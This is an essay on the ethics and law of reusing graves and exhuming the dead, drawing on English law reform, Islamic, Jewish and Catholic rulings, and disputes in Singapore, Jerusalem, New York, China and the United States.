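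In its consultation, the Law Commission asked whether to keep the 75-year wait before a grave can be reused or change it to a different period, such as 100 years. The association of parish and town councils argued for 75 (NALC, 2025). The Commission received 632 responses from religious groups, councils, cemetery staff, academics and members of the public, and opinions varied widely. It settled on 100 years, but would let London councils keep the 75-year period until 25 years after the new law passes.

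According to Local Government Lawyer's *Law Commission proposes overhaul of "complicated and out of date" laws*, the consultation paper acknowledged that these safeguards were "burdensome" and could reduce the number of graves that operators reuse. The Commission thought them worthwhile because they would reassure the public.

The Law Commission's proposals contain both a trade-off and something close to a side constraint. The Commission justifies wider reuse mainly as a more efficient use of land. But if a relative or the holder of the burial right objects to reuse, not even the government could overrule them, however badly the cemetery needs the space. The government could, however, overrule an unrelated member of the public who objects to the ending of a burial right.

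None of this is law yet. In the House of Lords on 22 April 2026, the justice minister Baroness Levitt welcomed the report but did not commit the government to its recommendations (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She said ministers wanted to avoid piecemeal changes that might make things worse. The Commission expects to publish a draft bill in mid-2028. Councils currently have no legal duty to provide burial space.

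### Does reuse wrong the dead?

Rugg and Holland argue that Parliament should allow lift and deepen in council cemeteries. They answer the objection that nobody should ever disturb the dead by arguing that hardly anyone believes this without exception. People approve when investigators open a mass grave to give the victims of an atrocity a decent burial, or when soldiers' bodies are moved from a battlefield to a war cemetery. Archaeology and anatomy cause unease for particular reasons, such as taking remains from a sacred place or treating them as laboratory material, but neither happens in lift and deepen.

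The examples rule out an absolute ban, but they give Rugg and Holland only weak support for reuse. The soldier gains a proper grave, whereas a Victorian in a London cemetery gains nothing by being moved down a few feet to make room for somebody else. The churchyards are a better precedent because parishes disturbed the dead there simply to make room, and thought it acceptable.

Perpetuity graves are a harder case because the buyers paid to be left alone. Defenders of posthumous harm argue that the buyers can still be harmed even if the dead feel nothing, because a harm need not be felt. If a man's closest friend betrays him for years and he never finds out, his life has still gone worse. But that man is alive when he is wronged. To explain how the dead can be harmed, the defenders say that the victim is the person who once lived, which seems to mean that opening a grave in 2026 can affect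 someone in 1860.

They avoid this by appealing to a Cambridge change, the philosophers' term for a change in what is true of someone without any change in that person. If Tom grows taller than Ann, Ann becomes shorter than Tom, although nothing has happened to her. Opening the grave makes it true of the Victorian buyer that her wish has failed, without changing anything in her life. Rugg and Holland cite the philosopher Wilkinson for the view that the harm occurs when the grave is opened, not when she formed the wish. At least one of them doubts that posthumous harm exists, but they accept it for the sake of argument.

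Rugg and Holland think that few buyers seriously expected to lie undisturbed for all time, and they cite Lord Stowell's scepticism as evidence that the idea was in doubt even then. Buyers feared that someone would disturb the body while it still had flesh on it, or that a wife or daughter would lie among unrelated men. Research on working-class families in north-west England supports this. Some families could afford only a common grave when a relative died, but later paid to have the body dug up and moved to a private one. Keeping the family together mattered more to them than leaving the body alone. Rugg and Holland conclude that lift and deepen would respect both concerns, since only bones would remain and the family would stay together at the bottom of the grave.

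This is persuasive about the fear of early disturbance but less so about sharing a grave with strangers. The new burial would put an unrelated person in a grave that the family had paid to keep for itself. Rugg and Holland say this would not mix the family with strangers, because the old remains would lie deeper in the grave, beneath the new burial, but a Victorian father might have disagreed. Stowell's opinion of 1820 is also weak evidence of what people believed when they bought graves from cemetery companies decades later.

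### A promise is harder to answer

Even if Rugg and Holland are right about what buyers wanted, the cemetery still made a promise. Suppose a widow paid extra for a perpetuity grave in 1860 because she was afraid of body-snatchers. She bought the grave for ever, not for as long as body-snatchers were a threat, and a seller can't normally take back what a customer has paid for just because her reasons for wanting it no longer apply. Her family also relied on the promise when they chose to bury later relatives beside her. On this view, reuse would be wrong because it breaks an agreement, even if the dead can't be harmed and no bones are left.

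Stowell might have replied that no cemetery could sell a permanent right to a grave, because one generation has no right to occupy the ground for ever. That is a good reason to stop promising permanence, but a weaker reason to break promises already made. Scotland made this distinction in 2026, when it limited new grave rights but left existing ones unchanged. The same approach would free little space in England's full cemeteries, because the old promises cover much of the ground.

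English law already meets part of the objection, because a council can't end a burial right in a London council cemetery if the owner objects in time. The promise therefore holds for as long as somebody living claims it. But an owner who doesn't object hasn't necessarily consented. A great-granddaughter in Canada may not know that the right exists, and she won't see a notice on a cemetery gate in London. The Commission's proposal to put notices online for a year would help a little.

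The promise also protects only the people who paid for it. Where nobody holds an exclusive right, a cemetery needs no legal steps before it reclaims a grave. Managers who cared only about keeping promises would reuse the public graves first, and the poor would lose their ground so that wealthier families could keep theirs. The promise is a strong reason to give families who hold a right a veto, but it does little to justify reusing the graves of everyone else.

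### How much should disgust count?

Rugg and Holland take seriously the disgust many people feel at the idea of reuse, but they don't think it should decide the policy. They connect this disgust to the care people show for the newly dead. Mourners cover a dead person's face, choose a grave with a pleasant view and worry that the ground is cold. They act as if the dead could still feel, even if they don't believe this. Reuse seems to threaten someone defenceless, and it makes people anxious about what will happen to their own bodies.

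This care is strongest just after a death, and reuse would come at least 70 years later. Rugg and Holland also suggest that the disgust partly reflects distrust. Villagers could accept reuse in a churchyard that their own congregation controlled, but people have less trust in a large council. If so, people object partly to who decides, and better regulation could answer that objection. Rugg and Holland weigh the disgust against the harm of doing nothing. Some London cemeteries have already put graves along paths and in areas set aside for parking, and scarcity pushes up the price of burial for people who can barely afford a funeral.

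Public opinion is less settled than the disgust suggests. Davies and Shaw surveyed more than 1,600 people in 1995 and concluded that people respond "in different ways depending on the information with which they are provided" (quoted in Rugg and Holland). If people are asked only about digging up graves, many may picture a recent coffin and a grieving family. They may answer differently if they know that the last burial was a century ago, that any relative can stop the work, and that the bones will go back into the same grave.

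## How do religions that forbid disturbing the dead make exceptions?

Safeguards may reassure someone who dislikes grave reuse because they distrust the council, but someone whose religion forbids disturbing the dead has less reason to change their mind, because a longer notice period doesn't remove the prohibition. Even a religious ban, which sounds like the strictest kind of side constraint, can have exceptions, and Muslim and Jewish scholars have spent centuries working out when people may open a grave. In Singapore, the government clears Muslim graves by the thousand, and the country's official Islamic council carries out the work.

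### Fifteen years in Singapore

Singapore has one cemetery that still accepts burials, at Choa Chu Kang. According to *Post-Death Matters*, the National Environment Agency's guide for families, a 15-year limit has applied to all graves since 1 November 1998. After that, the agency exhumes the remains and cremates them if the dead person's religion allows it, or otherwise reburies them in a smaller plot. Under its *Terms and Conditions for Lease of Burial Plots* (2025), the agency may also end a lease early if redevelopment affects the cemetery. The family gets no refund or compensation, and an advertisement in the media counts as notice.

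Singapore charges less for burials required by religion. Shafeeq (2026) reports in *Cremation, burial to cost more from 2027; ash-scattering will be cheaper* that a citizen's burial costs 315 Singapore dollars if their religion requires it and 940 if it doesn't. Those fees will rise to 400 and 1,200 dollars in January 2027, and the government will still bear up to about 90% of the cost of burials required by religion. The lower fee applies in the Muslim, Ahmadiyya, Jewish, Parsi and Baha'i sections. It shields these communities from the pressure to cremate, but their graves are still subject to the 15-year limit.

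In 2007 the agency replaced the traditional earth plots for Muslims with underground concrete crypts. Au Yong and Yuen (2017) report in the Straits Times that the agency modelled them on graves in Saudi Arabia. The crypts fit closer together, and earlier reports suggested they would keep the cemetery open until at least 2130.

The agency has also been clearing the older Muslim graves in phases. It finished clearing a group of graves from 1973 to 1980 in December 2010, according to NEA's *Choa Chu Kang Cemetery Exhumation (Phase 2b)*. NEA's *Choa Chu Kang Cemetery Exhumation Programme* gives June 2025 as the end of a later phase, which covered ten blocks of graves from 1990 to 2003. *Choa Chu Kang Muslim Cemetery*, a page by the grave monument builder KuburSearch, lists a further phase as under way, for graves from 2001 to 2009. A local member of parliament told Au Yong and Yuen that people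 who bury their relatives know it can't be for ever. That is fair to say of a burial in 2005, but there was no 15-year limit when families buried relatives in 1975.

The government sometimes clears graves to use the land for other purposes. The Singapore Land Authority's notice *Upcoming exhumation for Choa Chu Kang Cemetery Muslim graves* (2017) announced the exhumation of 5,000 Muslim graves to enlarge an airbase. The graves dated from 1998 to 2000, and relatives had until September 2018 to claim the remains before digging began, so even the newest graves lasted more than 17 years. Au Yong and Yuen put the eventual total for the airbase at 80,500 Chinese and Muslim graves.

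In Singapore, most exhumed Muslims are reburied in shared crypts. MustShareNews' *Graves At 10 CCK Muslim Cemetery Blocks To Be Exhumed* (2021) reported that each new crypt would hold eight sets of remains if relatives had claimed them and sixteen if nobody had. The National Environment Agency describes the new graves as "smaller individual plots", which is hard to reconcile with those numbers.

Relatives may watch the exhumation and reburial, and may ask to have other family members moved from elsewhere in the cemetery so that they all lie together. ISGN Ventures' *Services for the Community*, a newsletter that summarises the official notice, adds that any family member can stop such a move by objecting in writing. Families have no similar veto over graves the government has decided to clear.

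### 1970: whose land is it?

The Islamic Religious Council of Singapore (Majlis Ugama Islam Singapura, or MUIS) is the statutory body that oversees Muslim affairs. Its Fatwa Committee, chaired by the mufti, Singapore's highest Islamic office-holder, issues formal opinions on Islamic law. The committee first ruled on exhumation long before the 15-year limit existed.

In MUIS's *Fatwa on Exhumation 1970* (1970), the committee ruled that whether Muslim graves could be moved depended mainly on who owned the land and what they had agreed to. If the government had let people use its land under a temporary licence, it could ask for the grave sites back. Without such a licence, the graves had to stay if burials had gone on there for a long time. On private land, an owner who had never agreed to a burial could have the body moved even before it had decayed.

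The strictest rule covered wakaf, property that a Muslim has given permanently to a religious or charitable purpose. The committee gave the example of an owner who endows a field for Muslim burials "for a year". In its view the gift is valid but the time limit is void, so the field is wakaf for ever and the owner may not clear the graves when the year is over. The dead receive permanence here through a gift, whereas English cemetery companies sold it to families who could pay.

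The committee still allowed exceptions for wakaf land, but the English text is unclear about when they apply. It forbids moving the dead unless their bodies have completely decayed. It then adds that graves can be moved if they are in a Muslim country and moving them brings a general benefit to the Muslim community. Most old wakaf graves in Singapore qualify if decay is enough, but none do if all the conditions must hold, because Singapore, where Muslims are a minority, is not a Muslim country. Under either reading, anyone who moves remains must protect the dignity of the dead, wrap the remains in clean cloth and rebury them in another burial ground.

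### 1973: the man who moved his father

Three years later, under a new mufti, the committee considered a cemetery that had been out of use for 50 years and stood in the way of a construction project. MUIS's *Fatwa on exhumation 1973* (1973) is much more permissive. The committee called exhumation and reburial in another Muslim cemetery "recommended", provided that it served the welfare of the dead and the living. In Islamic law a recommended act earns merit and is not merely permitted, although the committee says in its closing sentence only that it "allows" exhumation.

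It relied on two hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad and his companions said and did. In one, the Prophet has the body of Abdullah bin Ubai taken out of its grave, rests it on his lap, clothes it in his own shirt and has it reburied. In the other, Jabir's father dies at the battle of Uhud and is buried in a grave with another man. Jabir does not want to leave him there, so after six months he digs his father up and buries him elsewhere.

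These precedents are strong evidence against an absolute ban, since no Muslim would easily accuse the Prophet of desecration. They give much less support to a construction project, because in both stories someone opened a grave out of concern for the man inside it, and nobody wanted the ground. The committee needed its test of welfare to extend Jabir's precedent to construction, and it did not explain what the dead would gain from the project or how much the living had to gain.

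Jabir's story also fits awkwardly with what Singapore has done since. Jabir moved his father out of a shared grave to give him his own, whereas the exhumation programme moves Muslims from their own graves into crypts with at least seven others. MUIS could answer that the Muslims who buried the dead of Uhud evidently thought sharing acceptable after a battle, when there were many bodies and little time. But that would justify sharing as a response to necessity, so MUIS would have to show that a shortage of land is a necessity of the same kind.

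The 1973 fatwa contains nothing about wakaf, full decay or Muslim countries. The committee may have thought those conditions irrelevant to the cemetery in question, or it may have changed its mind. An official who wanted to clear a wakaf cemetery would find the 1973 fatwa much more permissive than the earlier one.

### 2001: what is a grave for?

By 2001 the government was considering concrete graves, and officials planned to visit Rockhampton, Australia, to see a system already in use. The committee watched a video of the system. Despite its title, the committee's ruling, MUIS's *Fatwa on exhumation 2001* (2001), is mostly about construction.

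The committee worked out the purpose of each traditional requirement and then checked whether the new design met it. A grave has to keep wild animals away from the body and keep the smell in. A pit two and a half feet deep with a concrete lid can do both, so the grave does not have to be six feet deep or completely covered with earth. A headstone is not a religious obligation, so a plaque with the name is enough. But the committee objected to placing graves side by side, because visitors would have to walk over the dead to reach the grave they were visiting. It suggested slightly raised footpaths between the graves.

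The committee's only ruling on exhumed remains was that workers may rebury them horizontally or vertically. None of the three fatwas limits how many people may share a crypt or endorses a 15-year period. ISGN Ventures attributes the figures of eight and sixteen to NEA's guidelines. Since MUIS carries out the exhumations, it presumably accepts both, but the published rulings don't include its reasons.

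### Muslims in Britain disagree

Muslims in Britain have asked the same question, though they were not responding to a state programme. When the Law Commission was reviewing burial law, the National Burial Council, which represents Muslims on burial matters, sought a religious ruling on reuse. The scholar Yusuf Shabbir wrote the reply in November 2024, with the approval of two muftis, and Islamic Portal published it as *Re-use of Burial Grounds Consultation*.

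Shabbir permits reuse once the body has decomposed. He understands that this takes up to ten years for a coffin burial in Britain, though he wants experts to check. If gravediggers find the body intact, they must not reuse the grave. If they find a few bones, they may move them to one side and bury the next person there, even someone of the other sex. Many Muslim graves in council cemeteries have 100-year leases, and reuse requires the heirs' consent only until the lease ends.

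This is far more permissive on timing than the Law Commission's proposed minimum of 100 years, but stricter on religion than anything in the Commission's scheme. Shabbir rules that only members of the same faith should reuse a cemetery. A council could therefore wait 100 years, follow the statutory procedure, and still break his rule by burying a Christian in an old Muslim grave.

By contrast, *Grave concerns about reuse*, a 2016 post on the Burying our Differences research project's blog, quotes the Muslim Council of Scotland's response to a government consultation on reuse, which said that exhumation or any disturbance of a buried body was "not allowed except in extreme circumstances". A shortage of burial space that builds up over decades doesn't seem to be an extreme circumstance.

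The two positions probably conflict. They would be compatible if the Scottish council meant only bodies that had not yet decayed, but it was answering a question about old graves, so it probably meant bones as well. Both sides can cite authority. A well-known hadith compares breaking a dead person's bone to breaking a living person's, while the fourteenth-century jurist al-Zayla'i held that once a body has turned to dust, people may bury someone else in the grave, or even farm or build on the land. The dispute is about whether the prohibition protects the body, and so lapses when the body is gone, or protects the dead person's rest in that place, and so still applies after the body decays.

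The Dutch Muslim organisation that denied any Islamic "perpetual grave right" held a view closer to Shabbir's, while the woman in Dundee who hoped for a thousand years was closer to the Scottish council. All of them were sincere Muslims describing their own religion, so an official who consulted only one could easily get the wrong idea of what "Muslims believe".

### Jewish law and the passage of time

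Time matters much less in Jewish law. The Scottish Council of Jewish Communities told the same consultation that the body requires dignified treatment "not only before, but also after burial without any time limit". That rules out the reasoning based on the passage of time that Shabbir and many other Muslim scholars use, but it doesn't rule out every exception.

Joseph Karo's Shulchan Aruch, a sixteenth-century code of Jewish law that observant Jews still treat as authoritative, forbids moving a body or bones from one grave to another, even from a poor grave to a more honourable one. It also sets out the standard exceptions. Relatives may move someone to a family burial place, because people find it pleasant to rest with their ancestors, or to the Land of Israel. They may also move a body if they buried it intending to move it later. If water is getting into the grave, or outsiders may dig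 it up, moving the body is a duty.

These exceptions all depend on what is good for the dead person or what the mourners intended from the start. The Talmud, the central text of rabbinic law, also makes an exception for the good of other people. In the tractate Sanhedrin, the rabbis rule that a known grave must stay where it is, but that people may clear a grave that harms the public. Nobody may then profit from the site. A town could use this rule to remove a hazard, but not to sell the plot to a developer. The rule shows the difference between a constraint and a high price more clearly than anything in the Singapore fatwas, because it accepts public harm as a reason to move a grave but removes the financial motive. It doesn't define harm, so a planner could try to describe almost any obstacle that way.

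Jews have also dug up their dead as a matter of custom. Around the first century, many families in Jerusalem left a body in a rock-cut tomb for about a year, then gathered the bones into a stone box. Karo's code still includes mourning rules for the day someone collects a parent's bones. This practice was a form of secondary burial, and it fits the exception for people who intend from the start to move the body.

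That exception might even cover Singapore, where the 15-year limit applies on paper to the Jewish section too. Karo does not list the end of a lease as a reason for moving a body, but a family who knew about the limit when they chose the plot arguably buried their relative on the understanding that the grave was temporary. A rabbi might accept this argument, or might reply that the family never intended a temporary burial and had nowhere else to go.

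### The Catholic position

Catholics need fewer exceptions because their Church has no comparable ban. In *Reuse of Old Graves*, McNamara (2022), a priest and professor of liturgy in Rome, answered an English Catholic's question about plans to change the law. He could find no fundamental objection in canon law, the Church's legal system, to reusing graves, as long as people treat the dead with respect.

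Much of McNamara's case rests on custom. Italian cemeteries commonly exhume bodies after ten years in the ground or 40 years in a wall niche, and move them to small ossuaries. A family may extend the first period by 20 years. Remains with no family go to a common ossuary, where the cemetery keeps a record of each person so that it could still bury them individually. He notes that the Jesuits do much the same in their own crypt in Rome.

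He also argues that if the Church doesn't formally object to a civil law on burial, that law can't contradict Church doctrine. This inference is weak, because a church may put up with laws it dislikes. Hong Kong provides better evidence, because the Church runs cemeteries there itself. The diocese's Catholic Cemeteries (2026) sell "exhumable" lots for ten years. The family can extend the term once, by six years, and must have the remains moved when it ends.

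McNamara quotes the rules of one Irish county, which forbid disturbing human remains under any circumstances. Disturbing remains is routine among Italian Catholics, who have the same pope and canon law as Irish Catholics, so the difference must come from something other than doctrine.

### Conditions, and who declares them met

Muslim and Jewish scholars who forbid disturbing the dead also specify when the prohibition doesn't apply. Even the Muslim Council of Scotland allowed for exceptions in extreme circumstances. Most of these exceptions are too narrow to permit whatever people want. Karo's code does not include saving money among its reasons for an exception, and Shabbir would not let a cemetery reuse a grave with an intact body in it, however short of space it was. These limits fit the looser definition of side constraints, which allows particular exceptions. But the agreement between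 the religions is weaker evidence of a universal pattern than it looks, because Judaism, Christianity and Islam developed in contact with one another and share many stories and ideas.

The 1973 fatwa is the hardest to classify. Its phrase "the welfare of the deceased and the living" could set a real limit if each exhumation had to benefit the dead person as well as the living. If the phrase means only that the work should be respectful and the project useful, it comes close to ordinary weighing of harms and benefits.

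Some conditions also leave more to the judgement of the person applying them than others. A gravedigger can see whether a body has decayed, and would reach the same answer whoever employed him. Whether moving 5,000 graves serves the general welfare is a matter of judgement, so that condition gives a great deal of power to whoever decides. For the 80-year plan, an AI agent could use the register to establish that the graves were old enough to satisfy Shabbir, subject to what the gravediggers found. It could not use a register to establish whether the plan met the 1973 test, and the age of the graves would hardly matter to a rabbi applying Karo's code.

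Who has the right to make that judgement varies widely from place to place. In Singapore, any government agency may ask MUIS for a ruling, which the mufti's committee provides, according to MCCY's *Clarification on Muis Legal (Fatwa) Committee and Muslim Law*. Shabbir's opinion matters only to Muslims who trust him, and a family who dislike it can ask another scholar. Judaism has no single authority either, so a family normally consults its own rabbi.

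In Scotland, the original proposal let a religious community veto the reuse of graves in a Muslim or Jewish section. Burying our Differences points out that the final Act dropped this protection and doesn't require councils to consult any religious body. Relatives kept their veto, but a Jewish man with no surviving family depends on the council's good sense, even if his community objects.

### Is it only power?

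A sceptic could say that Singapore is no evidence of Islam's flexibility, because the state wanted the land and a council it had created found a religious reason to hand it over. On this view, giving way under pressure does not make a norm flexible.

A good deal of evidence supports the objection. According to *Administration of Muslim Law Act 1966*, a history from Singapore's National Library Board, the country's president appoints the mufti after consulting the president of MUIS. During the debate over the law that created MUIS, critics feared that a body with government-appointed leaders could become a political tool, and the responsible minister assured them that it would not. The critics' fear was general, but it applies to the exhumations, because MUIS both interprets the religious rule and, on NEA's appointment, carries out the digging. It would therefore find it awkward to rule that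 the digging was wrong. The committee also became more permissive between 1970 and 1973, when it had a construction project to consider. Norani Masuni, whose sister's grave the airbase would eventually displace, told Au Yong and Yuen: "We feel sad, but what can we do? A decision has been made."

Her resignation was hardly consent, but pressure can't explain the exceptions themselves, which are far older than Singapore. Al-Zayla'i wrote six centuries before the airbase. Shabbir, whom no government appointed, took a more permissive view of timing than Singapore's policy does, although the question he was asked stressed the shortage of land. The Fatwa Committee hasn't approved everything, either. It declared time limits on wakaf void, which can only make land harder to recover, and it rejected the tightest layout for the new graves.

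The objection that power explains the programme is weaker against reuse after decay, which has support from scholars with nothing to gain from it. It is strongest against moving graves for an airbase, which depends on the vague welfare test of 1973, and putting sixteen unclaimed people in one crypt, which none of the three fatwas explicitly supports. It would be stronger still if MUIS had no standing with the Muslims it ruled for. By contrast, at the Mamilla cemetery in Jerusalem, many Muslims rejected an Israeli-appointed Islamic judge's ruling that the ground had lost its sanctity.

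The Singapore government has also accepted a limit on how much land it saves. It could save more by cremating exhumed Muslims, as it does with people whose religions permit cremation. Instead it pays to rebury them all, including those no relative has claimed, whose cremation no family member would be there to oppose.

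## What happens when outsiders want the land?

In Singapore, a Muslim institution ruled on the clearance of Muslim graves and carried it out. Elsewhere, the people who want the land often have no tie to the dead buried there. If they thought those dead deserved no respect, that would be strong evidence against a shared principle. But both sides may accept the principle and disagree only about who has the right to decide. Most of the well-documented disputes are about that right, at least judging by what the parties say publicly.

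### Mamilla: who decides that a cemetery has ended?

Muslims used the Mamilla cemetery in Jerusalem for centuries, and *Bone Considerations* (Sulimani and Kletter, 2017) describes it as one of the city's largest and most important Muslim cemeteries. After the war of 1948 it lay on the Israeli side of the city, and Israel took it over as "absentee property", a legal category for what belonged to people who had fled or left. The city later turned the western part into a park and, in 1960, built a car park over another part. According to the Simon Wiesenthal Center's *Background to the Supreme Court Case*, the Israel Land Authority and the municipality then gave the center a site they jointly owned. The center, a Jewish human rights organisation based in Los Angeles, wanted to build a Museum of Tolerance there, and the builders found graves once work began.

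Muslim petitioners asked Israel's Supreme Court to stop the project. They included Sheikh Raed Salah, the head of Israel's Islamist movement, who said the museum would violate an ancient holy site (Gelfond Feldinger 2008, *Controversy over Israeli Tolerance Museum site*).

In reply, the museum's side relied on a religious ruling. In 1964 the president of the Muslim religious courts in Israel had declared the cemetery "abandoned", which on some readings of Islamic law means the ground is no longer sacred. The museum's side could also point to 1927, when the Supreme Muslim Council, which ran Muslim affairs in Palestine under British rule, had itself lifted the cemetery's sacred status and stopped further burials. In 1946 there were plans to put the headquarters of the Arab League there. The center's founder, Rabbi Marvin Hier, called the site "derelict land", according to The Arab American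 News.

The court dismissed the petition on 29 October 2008. In the passage the center quotes, the judges noted that the area had not had cemetery status for decades, that the planners had not known about the graves, and that nobody had opposed the plans during their preparation. Religion Clause's *Israel Supreme Court Permits Museum Construction Over Old Muslim Cemetery* (2008) adds that the judges gave weight to the lack of Muslim objections to the car park in 1960. These reasons concern official status and timing. As a condition, the judges required the museum and the state Antiquities Authority to agree on a plan either to remove the remains for reburial or to put a barrier between the graves and the foundations. Excavators opened many hundreds of graves, and the museum building now stands on the site.

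The objectors disputed nearly every fact the judges relied on. Dawn's *Museum of Tolerance turns into a bone of contention* reports that officials did not publish the Arabic notice that Israeli law required when they first proposed changing the area's status in 1955. Muslims filed objections over the following decades, without success. Many also reject the 1964 ruling because the judge who made it owed his post to the Israeli state. Silence in 1960 is weak evidence of consent, since Israel kept most of its Arab citizens under military government until 1966.

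The decision of 1927 is harder for the objectors to answer. If a Muslim council could end the cemetery's sacred status, then not all Muslims regarded the ground as untouchable for ever. But the council made that decision itself, and doing so did not give outsiders permission to make it.

Neither side argued that Muslim bones deserve no respect. The court required reburial or a barrier. After the judgment, BBC News reported, hundreds of Muslims marched to the cemetery. Cook's *Travesty of Tolerance on Display* quotes Hier dismissing the objections as "a land grab by Islamic fundamentalists". He was questioning the objectors' sincerity without disputing the value they appealed to.

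### New York: a burial ground on the map

In the eighteenth century, free and enslaved Africans in New York buried their dead outside the city. By the late twentieth century the site was in the middle of lower Manhattan, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, had chosen it for a 34-storey office tower.

Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act of 1966 applies to construction that the federal government pays for, according to the National Park Service's *History & Culture*. It requires an agency to find out what historic places a project might damage and to consult people about them, but the agency may then go ahead. GSA had a survey done in 1989. A map from 1755 showed the burial ground, but the archaeologists thought that nineteenth- and twentieth-century building work would have destroyed it, according to the New York Preservation Archive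 Project. However, excavators found skeletons in 1991. Within about a year they had removed 390 burials, and GSA meant to remove 200 more.

Black New Yorkers objected that a government agency was digging up their ancestors for an office block without asking them. They held demonstrations to make GSA negotiate, as one participant recalls in the New York Public Library's *Reflection and Remembrance* (2021). Archaeology Magazine credits a black congressman, acting on the advice of the city's first black mayor, with stopping the excavation. GSA changed the building's footprint to leave more of the burial ground undisturbed, and dozens of groups took part in formal consultation, according to ACHP (2018), the federal council that oversees the Section 106 process. The council presents the case as a success for that process, but it has an obvious interest in doing so, and most of the removals happened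 before the process worked.

By then the excavators had taken 419 people out of the ground. The descendant community supported a research project at Howard University, a historically black university in Washington, rather than insisting on immediate reburial. Scientists there studied the bones for about ten years under the anthropologist Michael Blakey. In 2003 the coffins travelled from Howard through Baltimore, Wilmington, Philadelphia, Newark and Jersey City. The National Park Service's *African Burial Ground* describes six days of ceremonies, with thousands of people at the departure and crowds along the route, before the reburial close to where the excavators had found the remains.

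A decade in a laboratory is a longer and more intrusive disturbance than lift and deepen. If the community had objected to disturbance as such, it would have objected to Howard too. The researchers had changed, and so had their questions and the people they answered to. But some activists did want all the digging to end, and they got part of what they wanted, because the 200 burials that GSA had planned to remove next stayed in the ground.

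### Zhoukou: two million tombs in nine months

In March 2012 the government of Zhoukou, a largely rural municipality of about 12 million people in China's Henan province, ordered villagers to move their family tombs out of the fields and into cemeteries because it wanted the farmland. Where families did not comply, it demolished the tombs by force. According to China Daily's *Half of tombs ordered demolished in Henan since rebuilt* (2013), by November it had demolished about 2.34 million tombs and recovered some 2,000 hectares, which works out to roughly 8.5 square metres per tomb.

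*No Room for the Dead*, an essay on grave relocation in China, puts the number of exhumed bodies at 2.5 million, or about one every ten seconds. The true number may be lower, since workers can flatten the mound over a grave without touching the body. More than half of the demolished tombs were back in the fields by early 2013, which would have been hard if all of those bodies had been moved to public cemeteries.

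Officials denied that they were simply destroying graves. China Daily's *Tomb relocation suspended after triggering concerns* (2012) reports that they offered free cremation and planned more than 3,000 rural public cemeteries for the ashes. It also describes a common belief in China that a well-placed ancestral tomb brings a family luck and that damage to it brings disaster. A free place in a public cemetery does not replace such a tomb for a villager who believes this.

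Much of the public criticism was about how the reform was carried out. ChinaFile's *When Tradition is Flattened by Policy*, an opinion piece from the Chinese magazine Caixin, accepts that China's shortage of farmland made funeral reform "unavoidable". It objects that under civil law a grave belongs to the next of kin, and that people in China regard digging one up as "viciously degrading". China Digital Times, a site that follows Chinese media, likewise found that many critics accepted the need for reform, and even for more cremation, but were mainly offended by how brusquely the city acted.

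In November 2012, during the campaign, China's central government revised its funeral rules and took away local officials' power to use force against graves that broke them. Arab News' *China city halts grave clearing campaign* (2012) cites a local official who said the campaign had stopped as a result. But AsiaNews' *Henan, economic growth does not even spare the dead or cemeteries* quotes a spokesman for the office in charge, who said the government had "no intention of stopping the campaign". Meanwhile, the villagers rebuilt their tombs.

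Singapore also cleared many graves without giving families a veto, but many families there had known of the time limit when they chose the grave, and an Islamic council had ruled that exhumation was permissible. Families in Zhoukou had buried their dead in land their villages farmed, with no time limit, and were then ordered to clear the graves. That difference may partly explain why families in Singapore were resigned while those in Zhoukou were furious, although people in Singapore also had less chance of getting the policy reversed.

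### When the law requires consent

In the United States, Native American descendants have stronger rights than the objectors in New York had. For generations, soldiers, collectors and archaeologists dug up Native American graves and sent the contents to museums. Congress responded with the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act of 1990, which gives rights over remains first to lineal descendants, and otherwise to Indian tribes and Native Hawaiian organisations. The order of priority among these groups depends on where the remains came from and which group has the closest cultural tie to them. The current regulations took effect in January 2024. How much say a tribe has depends largely on where the remains are.

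| Where the remains are | What the Act and its regulations require |
|---|---|
| Tribal land, planned excavation | The tribe's consent |
| Federal land, planned excavation | Consultation with the tribes; the agency decides |
| Federal or tribal land, accidental find | Work nearby must stop, normally for about 30 days |
| Collection of a museum or federal agency | Consent before any exhibition, access or research; return to descendants or affiliated tribes that ask for it |
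| Private or state land | No rule on excavation; state law applies |

A tribe can refuse an excavation on its own land, but on federal land it has only a right to be heard, and the agency can dig even if the tribe objects. The biggest change in the 2024 regulations was to the rules on collections. Museums must now obtain "free, prior and informed consent" before they let anyone study or display Native American remains, and must give weight to Native American traditional knowledge when deciding which tribe the remains belong to. The Act doesn't apply to remains found on a private building site unless a museum or federal agency later acquires them, and it generally gives no claim to a tribe that the federal government doesn't recognise.

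A law that gives the decision to relatives has to define who counts as a relative. In 1996 two young men found a skeleton some 8,500 years old by the Columbia River, near Kennewick in Washington State. Tribes in the region called him the Ancient One and wanted to rebury him, and a group of scientists sued for the right to study him. In 2004 a federal appeals court sided with the scientists because nobody had shown that the remains were related to any existing tribe. A 2015 DNA study found that he was closer to modern Native Americans than to any other living people, Congress ordered his return, and the tribes reburied him in 2017. The dispute was only partly about who had the authority to decide. The tribes thought that studying him was itself a wrong to him, while the scientists thought that knowledge about someone so ancient belonged to everybody. A ruling on who his relatives were could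 decide the case without resolving that disagreement.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, also connects remains with consent, but more loosely. Article 12 recognises a right to have human remains repatriated, to protect religious and cultural sites, and to visit those sites in private. Article 32 requires states to consult indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" their free and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. Lawyers disagree about whether a people who have been properly consulted can then say no. The Declaration has no article about building over graves, and it isn't legally binding in itself.

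No American law gives the descendants of enslaved people comparable rights. Congress set up a grant programme for African American burial grounds in 2022, but a grant doesn't give anyone the power to stop construction on them.

### A data centre in Virginia

A dispute in Stafford County, Virginia, shows what happens without such rights. The company Metts LC applied to build three data centre buildings and an electrical substation on 99 acres of farmland, according to *The New Battle for Potomac Creek*, an article by two opponents of the project (Eastland and Singh, 2026). The land contains the cemetery of the Seddons, a merchant family who enslaved people there. County staff called it "one of the most significant historic cemeteries in Stafford County", according to FXBG Advance's *Stafford Planning Commission to Hold Public Hearings on Two Data Center Projects*. Four Seddons have elaborate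 headstones, and surveyors had seen signs of a dozen or more unmarked graves, probably of people the family enslaved.

In May 2026 the county's planning commission voted 5–0 to recommend refusal. One commissioner spoke of "the desecration of any graveyard in Stafford County", according to Potomac Local News' *Stafford panel rejects data center over cemetery* (2026). Some objectors also had other complaints, such as the risk to the creek. But for the commission's chairwoman, at least, the graves seem to have been the deciding reason and not a pretext for opposing data centres. She said that if the county had to have another one, this was probably the place for it.

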